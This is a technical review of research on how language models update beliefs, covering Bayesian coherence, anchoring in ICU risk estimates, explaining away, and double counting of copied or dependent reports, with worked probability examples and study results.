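A model might correctly give cancer a prior of 1% but raise the probability to only 2.5% after the positive test, which is too small an increase. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this kind of updating, the Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC), which compares a model's change in belief with the change its own likelihoods imply.

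For two rival claims c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the two changes are

expected update = log [ P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

By Bayes' rule, when a model sees new evidence, the change in its log odds between two claims should equal the log likelihood ratio of the evidence under those claims. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between these two quantities over many claims and pieces of evidence. In one example, the claims are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Imran and colleagues calculated each probability from the model's token probabilities and used separate runs for the prior, the likelihood and the posterior.

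They ran 6,460 such comparisons on models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. The BCC rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. It was 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.743 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model.

Yet every model updated too little. When Imran and colleagues plotted observed updates against expected ones, every model's slope was below 1, and the slopes for the smallest and largest models of each family were between 0.295 and 0.482. The BCC doesn't measure this, because a model that always updates half as much as it should has a perfect correlation of 1. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's slope of 0.457, a positive mammogram would raise the probability of cancer from 1% to 2.5%.

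The slopes may overstate the problem. Errors in measuring the expected updates would flatten the slope even if a model updated perfectly. Slopes were also lower where the model assigned the evidence sentence a lower probability, so part of the effect may come from the sentence's wording rather than the model's beliefs. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, so the result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots.

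Larger models trained as assistants can err in the other direction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed seven open models, of 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a biased coin one at a time and asked them to predict the next flip. With no prior knowledge of the coin, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so 15 heads in 20 flips gives 16/22, or 0.73. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions often went too close to 0 or 1.

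The question may partly explain the overshooting, since a model can be sure that "heads" is the best prediction without being sure how the coin will land.

Predictable swings in a model's beliefs are another sign of overreaction. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of its next change in belief, because if it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already be more confident today. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they chose experiments and found that they overreacted to new data. The first results overwrote most of their prior beliefs, and later updates were closer to correct. This is evidence against the common worry that models cling to their initial beliefs.

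The order of evidence can also distort the result, although it should make no difference when the pieces of evidence are independent given the claim. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models acting as jurors became much less likely to convict when weak evidence came after strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

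Irrelevant evidence should not change a model's confidence in its answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with different kinds of evidence. GPT-4o's average confidence in its answers was 0.925 with no evidence, 0.986 with a correct supporting passage, and 0.861 with a passage from an unrelated question. GPT-4o also lowered its stated confidence when the evidence contradicted the right answer, which GPT-3.5 did not reliably do. Both models are old, but the test shows that a model can respond well to good evidence and still become less confident after reading an unrelated passage.

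### A patient's changing risk

Updating matters in intensive care because a patient's condition changes by the hour. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At successive points in each patient's stay, they asked language models for the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

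Each question was asked once with only the patient's current condition and once with the model's own previous assessment added. Adding the assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points in all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

They then kept the patient's data fixed and replaced the previous assessment with a risk they chose. Changing that risk from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. The shift was 24.5 points when they repeated the experiment for a different outcome, whether the patient would need drugs to support blood pressure.

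Whether 26.2 points is too large a shift depends on what the previous figure represents. If it were a true prior, based on information that the current data do not contain, the shift would be rather small. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate would move by the full 80 points if the current data favoured neither outcome, and by only 26 points if the data were about 25 times as likely under one outcome as under the other. But Zeng and Zhang made the figure up, so a model that could recognise this should have ignored it. A real earlier assessment falls between these two cases, because it draws on older measurements that overlap with the current ones. A model that treats it as fresh evidence counts some of the same information twice, as with a copied news story.

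The 26.2 points therefore measure how strongly an earlier number influences the model, but not how large its mistake is. Comparing its predictions with patient outcomes gives better evidence of harm, but the predictions were already poor without the previous assessment. The model's Brier score was 0.281 without that assessment and 0.284 with it, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

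The model also reacted more to deterioration than to improvement. When Zeng and Zhang altered the breathing measurements to show strong deterioration, the estimated risk rose by 45 points, while a matching improvement lowered it by 26. The difference remained after they allowed for how much room the estimate had to rise or fall. This difference is an error only if both changes are equally informative about the patient's future, and matched changes in the measurements may not be.

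Prompts that told the model to examine the evidence first, or not to anchor on its earlier assessment, did not restore reliable updating. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule that accepted a revision only when the patient's breathing measurements supported it. The accepted revisions were more reliable but fewer.

### Equal estimates with unequal weight

A model's current estimate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give a 0.5 chance of heads on the next flip. After one more head, the first estimate should rise to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

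Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how much weight models give to old evidence when they receive new evidence. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of earlier coin flips, either as a full record (H, T, H and so on) or as a summary of the counts. They then added new flips, measured how far each model's estimate moved, and calculated how many new flips the old evidence was worth to the model. An ideal observer would give 64 old flips the same weight as 64 new ones, in either format.

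The models treated 64 coin flips as equivalent to between 20 and 53 flips when given a record of them, and to between 9 and 151 when given a summary. If the old flips include 32 heads and 16 new flips include 12, the correct estimate of the probability of heads is 0.55. A model that treats the old flips as only 9 would estimate 0.65, and one that treats them as 151 would estimate 0.52, although both would have estimated 0.50 before the new flips. The largest models were no closer to treating the old flips as 64 than the smallest were.

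This problem matters in practice because chat systems often replace a long conversation with a summary. A summary can preserve a model's current answer but still make the model update too little or too much on later evidence. Li and colleagues found a simple remedy for coin flips. When the model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, 64 old flips carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones in either form. However, the answer followed the written counts even when they were wrong.

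### Explaining away

New evidence can also make two independent events dependent. For example, suppose strikes and storms at a port are independent, each has a probability of 0.1, and a shipment is late exactly when at least one of them occurs. The probability of a late shipment is then 0.19, so learning that a shipment is late raises the probability of a strike from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that there was also a storm lowers it back to 0.1, because the storm already accounts for the delay. This is called explaining away. Someone who still treats strikes and storms as independent after learning of the delay is neglecting this correlation.

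Psychologists draw this arrangement as a collider, with arrows from two causes meeting at one effect. In 2017 Rehder and Waldmann asked 48 students eleven questions about such cases, and two later studies asked language models the same questions. In one scenario, both high urbanisation and low interest in religion cause high socio-economic mobility. The student or model learns some of these facts and rates the likelihood of another from 0 to 100.

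Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared four models with students on explaining away, which means rating one cause of an observed effect as less likely after learning that another cause is present. GPT-4o did this most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when told that the other was present. These two models also treated the causes as related when given no information about the effect, a mistake that students tend to make to a lesser degree.

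*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), a follow-up with more than 20 models, found that most of them explained away more strongly than the students did and correctly treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown. Adding irrelevant text to the question weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

Explaining away can be too strong. The questions give no probabilities, so they determine its direction but not its size. Given that the effect occurred, the researchers measured the size as the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present. In the port example this is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If 30% of shipments are late even without a strike or a storm, the probability of a strike given a late shipment and no storm is only 0.27, and the difference falls to 0.17. The students'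 figure was about 0.1. Dettki and colleagues found that people seemed to allow for causes that the question did not mention, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. That helps in a textbook problem, but a model that reasons this way about a real delay would lower the probability of a strike too much when told of a storm.

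## Reports that share a source: tests with a known right answer

In the strike example, a second news report multiplies the odds by six again if its reporter worked independently and leaves them unchanged if the reporter copied the first story. Most real cases lie between these extremes. For example, two reporters may interview different dock workers but rely on the same union official. The second report then adds evidence, but less than the first. To test whether a model double counts in such cases, we have to know how much the second report should add.

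### What dependent reports are worth

The calculation is simplest for estimates of a quantity, such as several analysts' estimates of a company's revenue. Suppose each estimate equals the true figure plus a normally distributed error with variance v, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ. The average of k estimates then has an error variance of

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

because the sum of the k errors contains k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv, and averaging divides the total by k². The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of v/m. The two are equal when

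m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, three estimates are therefore worth about 1.9 independent ones, and ten are worth 2.7. No number of them is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives this formula for reports that AI systems produce from a single document, where ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document. Rereading the document averages out mistakes in reading it but can't remove mistakes in the document.

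The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses a model in which the right answer is exact. In the strike example, each source forms a view on whether there will be a strike, which is right with probability a, and then issues three reports. Each report gives the source's view with probability 1 − e and the opposite with probability e, independently of the other two. A single report is therefore right with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Shao and colleagues keep this at 0.65 and vary a and e, so that reports from one source range from independent to identical. They measure dependence as the correlation between two such reports being correct, which is 0 for independent reports and 1 for copies.

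At a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. Three "yes" reports can come from a source whose view is "yes" or, if all three reports reverse it, from one whose view is "no":

P(three yes | strike) = 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

P(three yes | no strike) = 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The likelihood ratio is 2.87, so with even prior odds the probability of a strike is 0.74. Three independent reports would give a ratio of (0.65/0.35)³, or 6.4, and a probability of 0.86. The table shows how the value of agreeing reports falls as dependence rises. Value is measured in log-odds, with one independent report counted as 1.

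| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three reports are worth | Probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The formula for normal errors gives 1.88 and 1.36 in the two middle rows, which is slightly too high.

If a source's three reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report for the majority side, however strongly the reports depend on each other. The probability of two "yes" reports and one "no" is 3e(1 − e) × 0.65 if there will be a strike and 3e(1 − e) × 0.35 if there won't. The ratio is 0.65/0.35, the same as for a single "yes" report. Dependence therefore matters only when all three reports agree.

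The correct probability can't be worked out from the reports alone. Bara gives the example of two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time. The correct probability is 0.70 if one is a copy of the other and 0.845 if they are independent. Someone who sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so the answer must be wrong by at least 0.07 in one of them. A test of how well a model weighs dependent reports therefore has to include a description of how the reports arose.

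### Four models and 2,976 cases

Shao and colleagues gave models six reports in each case, three from each of two sources. The prompt included the prior probability, how the reports arose, the values of a, e and the dependence, and which source each report came from. In one case the prior was 0.5 and the dependence was 0.3. One source gave three "yes" reports, and the other gave two "yes" and one "no". With the dependence taken into account, the two sources count as 1.70 and 1 independent "yes" reports, which gives a probability of 0.84. A model that treated all six reports as independent would count five "yes" reports against one "no", a net of four, and answer 0.92.

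There were 2,976 cases, 744 at each of the four dependence levels, with priors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The score was the squared distance between the model's answer and the exact probability. On average, this equals the amount by which the model's Brier score exceeds that of a forecaster who always gives the exact probability, so the researchers could score answers without waiting for outcomes.

The four main models were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with a low reasoning setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 with its thinking mode off, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with no reasoning. Two older open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, answered the same cases after being told not to show their reasoning. The table shows how much weight each model effectively gave to three agreeing reports from one source, again in units of one independent report.

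| | Independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2,975. The weights for the other four models are rougher summaries, because their answers did not follow a consistent formula.

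Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, but only part of the excess is double counting. Even for independent reports, where there is nothing to double count, its weight was 3.9, or 1.3 times the exact weight, so it overreacts to evidence in general. The ratio rose to 2.9 for copies, and that increase is correlation neglect. With even prior odds, Haiku's weight for three copies gives a probability of about 0.86, which would be right for three independent reports. The correct probability for copies is 0.65.

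Luna made the opposite mistake, moving only about 28% as far from the prior as the evidence justified. More than half of its answers repeated the prior, which is correct only when the two sources cancel out.

The experiment can't show whether these gaps come from the models or from their reasoning settings, since the two models that reasoned were also the stronger ones. Written reasoning clearly matters for Haiku, though. When Shao and colleagues reran 998 of the cases and told the models not to show their reasoning, Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of its answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75.

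Shao and colleagues registered two main tests on October 28, 2026, before they collected the data. One measured whether the models gave agreeing reports less weight, relative to split ones, as dependence rose from 0.3 to 0.6. A model that ignores dependence scores 0, and exact answers score 0.428. The four main models averaged 0.259, with a 95% interval of 0.182 to 0.337, so as a group they took dependence into account. Nearly all the evidence for this came from Opus and Sol, which each scored 0.431. The scores of Haiku (0.219) and Luna (−0.043) were too uncertain to distinguish from 0.

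Averages across models can hide individual models' errors. At a dependence of 0.3, the four models' average weight was 1.68, almost exactly right, because Haiku's overweighting offset Luna's underweighting.

The other registered test was whether listing the reports under source headings helped more with copies than with independent reports. There was no difference (0.0004, with an interval of −0.0023 to 0.0031). But with copies, the headings affected the two open models in opposite ways, cutting Qwen's error from 0.097 to 0.062 and roughly doubling Gemma's, from 0.084 to 0.166.

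### Counting each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the model to take each source, "use only its earliest original report and count it once", and ignore its other two reports. This is correct when the reports are copies, but it discards information when they are partly or fully independent. Three reports from one source can have unrelated errors, as when one newspaper interviews three witnesses who have never met.

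If the six reports are independent, all six are "yes", and the prior odds are even, the correct probability is 0.98. The rule keeps only two reports and gives 0.78. It does even worse when a source's reports disagree and the earliest is in the minority. If one source has three "yes" reports and the other has a "no" followed by two "yes" reports, the correct probability is 0.92, but the rule gives 0.50.

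The table gives the average squared distance from the exact answer with and without the instruction.

| Model | Instruction | Independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Sol | without | 0.0001 or less | 0.0001 or less | 0.0001 or less | 0.0001 or less |
| Opus 5.5 and Sol | with | 0.0441 | 0.0230 | 0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| Haiku 5.5 | without | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
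| Haiku 5.5 | with | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |
| Luna | without | 0.0789 | 0.0473 | 0.0426 | 0.0293 |
| Luna | with | 0.0648 | 0.0451 | 0.0379 | 0.0263 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case, so they replaced nearly perfect answers with the rule's less accurate ones. For independent reports, this raised the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.177, an increase of a third. Haiku also followed the rule closely, which made it less accurate at the two lower levels of dependence and more accurate at the two higher ones.

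Luna's error fell even though it mostly did not follow the rule. With independent reports, the rule gave an answer other than the prior in 415 cases, and Luna's answer matched it in only one. The instruction seems to have helped by making Luna repeat the prior less often. The improvement was clear only for independent reports, where the rule itself is least accurate. Checking whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor way to find out whether the instruction helps. Shao and colleagues recommend running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers and comparing the Brier scores.

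A different rule would have cost less. The next table gives the error that each rule makes when someone applies it perfectly.

| Rule | Independent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority view once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

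Counting the majority view is exactly right when sources are split and too cautious only when they agree. Shao and colleagues did not give models this rule, so their result is stronger evidence against one form of the instruction than against the general idea. They also tried a note without numbers, telling models that copies add nothing and that they should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. In the four main models, the note never raised the error by more than 0.0002, but it also helped little. With copies, it lowered Haiku's error by 0.003, while the count-once instruction lowered it by 0.030.

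### Other tests with exact answers

Bara measured how much a language model's reports depend on each other. A small model of the Claude Haiku class read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, the second's as a percentage of the first, and the third's as growth over an earlier quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. The memos were slightly wrong. Bara collected up to 32 estimates from the same memo and combined them with a formula that treated them as independent.

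A 95% interval should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The intervals did so 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% of the time with 32, because they became much narrower while the estimates hardly became more accurate. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the same formula produced intervals that contained the true revenue 93% of the time.

Allowing for the shared memo fixed most of the problem but not all of it, because the model also tended to make the same calculation mistakes each time it read a memo. The correlation between these mistakes was about 0.72. By Bara's figures, 32 estimates from one memo were equivalent to about 1.2 independent estimates, compared with about 2.8 if the mistakes had been independent. A formula that allowed for both kinds of dependence gave intervals that contained the right answer 94% to 95% of the time, but Bara decided to test it only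 after seeing the simpler correction fall short.

This experiment shows that asking one model to read the same document many times gains little. It doesn't show that language models neglect correlation, because a formula combined the estimates.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) also combined models' reports with a formula. Each agent (a model working on part of a task) saw its own reading from a machine plus some evidence that all the agents shared, and reported a probability that the machine was in a certain state. The formula corrected for the shared evidence, which should be counted only once. For example, if the shared evidence makes a fault three times as likely as not, and each of two agents' private readings triples the odds again, each agent reports odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 81 to 1, which counts the shared factor of three twice, so the correct odds are 27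 to 1. With two Qwen models, the corrected formula gave the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of evidence. In another task, where the agents had to judge whether specifications were compatible, the same method was right in only 44 of 60 cases, although the Qwen models' individual probabilities were exact. Sending the specifications to one model gave 60 out of 60, so correcting for shared evidence can't recover details that a probability leaves out.

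*Copies or Sources?*, a 2026 paper by Gao and colleagues, has a language model combine the reports. Shao and colleagues explain that this task has an exact answer for independent sensors and for copies, which should add nothing, but not for model-written summaries, which fall in between. They also report that telling models about the sources reduced the effect of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This loss is small, since a single report that is right 65% of the time should shift the log-odds by 0.62, but it is the same kind of mistake as counting each source only once when its reports are independent.

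### Being told and having to notice

Opus and Sol's near-perfect scores show that they can do the calculation when a prompt supplies every number. A reader of news articles also has to notice when reports share a source and estimate how strongly those reports depend on each other, which these tests did not require.

Shao and colleagues relaxed part of this in a follow-up on 998 cases. They removed a and e from the prompt and described the dependence only as "low", "moderate", "high" or "very high". Opus's weight for three agreeing reports was 1.86 when the dependence was 0.3 and 1.36 when it was 0.6, and Sol's weights were 1.71 and 1.23. The exact weights are 1.70 and 1.27, so both models still discounted agreeing reports by about the right amount. They matched the exact probability much less often, as expected when the prompt gives a word like "moderate" instead of a number. The prompt still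 identified the source of every report. The follow-up was unregistered and ran at a different time from the main experiment.

Labels like these are only useful if they are correct. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claim about where evidence came from changed how much weight models gave the evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the claim. Anyone who can edit the text can exploit this. Without labels, similar wording is a weak clue to a shared source. Bara tested a program that estimated how many separate memos a set of reports came from by grouping reports with similar explanations. Changing only the wording of the explanations shifted its estimate by 1.4 memos on average, while raising the true number from one to four shifted it by only 0.04.

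Researchers often treat noticing that reports share a source as a separate problem. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), for example, gives models the history of each report and leaves discovering that history to other work. Noticing a shared source may not be enough, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) argues from papers about the same medical trial. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), identical copies of a news report moved some models from "unsure" to "true".

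## Copied news, repeated trials and agreeing agents

News pages and medical papers rarely state how much they depend on each other, so a language model that uses them to answer questions has to detect copies itself.

News outlets often publish nearly identical articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* examines 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. A program compared their wording and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers then labelled 150 of the matched pairs with help from an AI assistant. In 52 pairs both outlets had printed the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 31 they shared a syndicated article, a press release or another outlet's text. The other 27 were false matches, such as two pages with the same login notice, but removing repeated notices left the overall share at 18.9%.

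The true share is probably higher. The articles make up only about 28% of a larger collection, so the matching articles for many copies are missing. The program also can't detect reworded copies. When three language models each rewrote the same 200 articles, it matched none of the rewrites to the originals.

### Three reprints of an invented claim

To test how models treat such copies, the researchers wrote false claims about fictional people, for example that Ta Tasken was born in Lima. They showed models each claim in one or more short reports from invented outlets and asked whether it was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. Llama 3.2 (Meta, 3 billion parameters) and phi4 (Microsoft, 14 billion parameters) are small open models.

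| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
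| The same, with a note that they rewrite one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Accepting one of these claims is not a mistake in itself, because the models knew nothing about the people and accepted true claims about other invented people at nearly the same rates. The mistake is accepting more of the claims after three reprints than after one report, since the reprints add little or no evidence. For Llama 3.2, 52 of the 80 claims went from "false" to "true" and none went the other way. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash's acceptance rate had almost no room to rise.

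A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how far a model's probability moved, so the researchers also offered "unsure" as a third answer. With that option, phi4 called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%. Copies therefore do affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, although the effect was mostly not visible with the yes-or-no question.

The note about the shared source should return each model to roughly the belief it had after one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the claims, including the true ones, although it had believed 64% of the false ones after a single report. Flash accepted 79% when the note accompanied three copies and 20% when it accompanied ten, although ten reprints are no weaker as evidence than three. Both Gemini models seem to have treated the note as a warning about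 the claim. A false note calling the copies independent had no significant effect on any model.

All four models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which weighted copies correctly when the prompt described them, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to what current models do.

A test of older models on real web pages gave a similar result. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected paragraphs for and against 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For 200 of the questions, four models read up to ten paragraphs that opposed their initial answer. The paragraphs came either from different pages or from one page that a language model had paraphrased several times. A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer in 63.7% of cases with different pages and 75.6% with paraphrases. The other three models changed their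 answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often with paraphrases.

With 200 questions, a gap of 6 points in one model could be chance, but all four models showed a gap in the same direction. Part of the gap may arise because a language model's paraphrase can be clearer than a paragraph copied from a web page. Repetition had less influence when the model first read one paragraph on each side. Telling the models to reason step by step made almost no difference.

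### Removing the copies first

A program can also remove copies before the model reads anything. In a simulation from the same study as the news experiment, one model kept learning from the news and needed a second model to approve each claim. Every false claim arrived as one original and ten copies. The approving model saw either all the reports so far or one report from each group of detected copies.

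| Approving model | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, copies removed | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| phi4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Removing copies helped every model and cost few true claims. It helped Flash least, because Flash tends to believe the first report it sees.

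A simpler rule, which accepts any claim with two separate sources, accepted 57% of the copied lies and rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source. The program recognises a lightly edited copy 92% of the time and treats any copy it misses as a second source. The chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is therefore 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57.

Reworded copies require a different test. A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter working independently tends to add new ones. The researchers therefore treated a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, figures and quotations were new. They ran this test together with the wording comparison on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted the claims. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 0.67 to 0.14 for plain rewrites and to 0.34 when the rewriting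 model had added invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too.

The test works less well on ordinary journalism. Among pairs of articles that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports, but it caught only 11 of 63 articles that shared a source with an earlier one. A journalist who reworks an agency story usually adds some names and figures, so the test classifies the new article as independent. Comparing texts also can't detect two outlets that agree on the same lie and write it up separately.

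### Two papers from one trial

Medical papers can also repeat evidence, because a large clinical trial often leads to several papers, and the later ones reanalyse the same patients. The papers have different titles, dates and findings, so readers can't identify the connection from the wording, but they often can from trial registration numbers.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* tests whether models allow for this. One claim it uses is that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The model first gets the main paper from the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main paper from a different trial, ARISE. The researchers built three such sets of papers, about migraine, asthma and kidney disease, and gave GPT-5.5 two tasks in separate sessions.

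In the first task, the model was given both candidate papers and chose the one that added independent evidence. GPT-5.5 was right in 10 of 10 calls for each set, with the order of the papers reversed in half of them. In the second task, it was given the first paper and one added paper, and judged how well the evidence supported the claim and whether the added paper was "independent corroboration". It wrongly gave that label to the second paper from the same trial in 5 of 5 calls for each set. When nothing new had been added, as with exact repeats, it treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged in all 45 calls.

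In two later sets, on early HIV treatment and on lung cancer, the researchers added an instruction to group the papers by trial and credit each trial only once as corroboration. In both sets, GPT-5.5 made the error in 4 of 5 calls without the instruction and in none with it, and it still credited the independent trial every time. The instruction lets the model read every paper and take added detail from a second paper on the same trial, so it discards less than telling a model to read only each source's first report. It did not help two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, which made the error in all five calls with and without it.

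This small study covers 14 medical claims, only five of which isolate the question of shared trials. The researchers ran each prompt five times, which shows that the model's answer is stable but doesn't add cases. They also chose the claims by hand. The error occurs in these examples, but its frequency across the medical literature is unknown.

The two tasks also used different instructions. The first defined independent evidence and stated that a follow-up paper on the same trial does not count. The plain version of the second gave no definition, so GPT-5.5 may have used "independent corroboration" loosely, to mean a separate paper that agrees. The label also doesn't measure how much the second paper raised the model's confidence. The researchers did not use the model's support score to measure the error because a later analysis can legitimately raise that score.

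### Recognising a problem and acting on it

A loose reading of one label can explain GPT-5.5's behaviour, since stating the rule corrected it. It does not explain the behaviour of Qwen3-4B, which kept counting the second kidney paper as further evidence even when the prompt said that it came from the same trial. Some models evidently can fail to use a relevant fact stated in the prompt.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds the same gap outside news and medicine. Models judged a proposed answer in one session and solved the problem with that answer shown in another. In one example, the proposed answer was a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct result is 127. On logic problems, where a proposed solution had to satisfy a list of conditions, models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.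 Models used their own checks most where checking took little work, and longer reasoning reduced the problem in one model.

The researchers could also tell from a Llama model's internal activity whether it had judged the proposed answer valid. Altering that activity barely changed the model's final answer, but the equivalent intervention in a Gemma model changed its answer. The effect of a model's judgment on its final answer therefore varies between models, and a model may judge an answer correctly without using that judgment.

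Models are also bad at identifying what influenced their answers. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B removing which paragraph would change its answer most, then removed each paragraph in turn to check. The model was right for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among about nine paragraphs per question.

Asking a model in a separate session whether two reports share a source is therefore a weak safeguard. Including the grouping in the request for a conclusion worked for GPT-5.5. The medical study did not test whether it would help to give the model its own answer about the shared trial before it weighs the evidence.

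### When a repeat is worth something

A reprint can provide some evidence that a story is true. Editors choose which agency stories to run, and some check them first. If they reject false stories more often than true ones, a printed story is slightly more likely to be true than an unprinted one.

The size of that effect depends on how selective the editors are. Suppose a paper prints an agency's story with probability 0.5 if the story is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each reprint then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. In the strike example, the first report brought the probability of a strike to 0.90. A reprint would raise it to 0.92, whereas a second independent report would raise it to 0.98. If false stories are more striking and editors print them more often, a reprint is weak evidence against the story. British evidence suggests that checking is limited. A 2008 study by Lewis,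 Williams and Franklin, which *Copies Are Not Confirmations* cites, found that most articles in the national press relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material.

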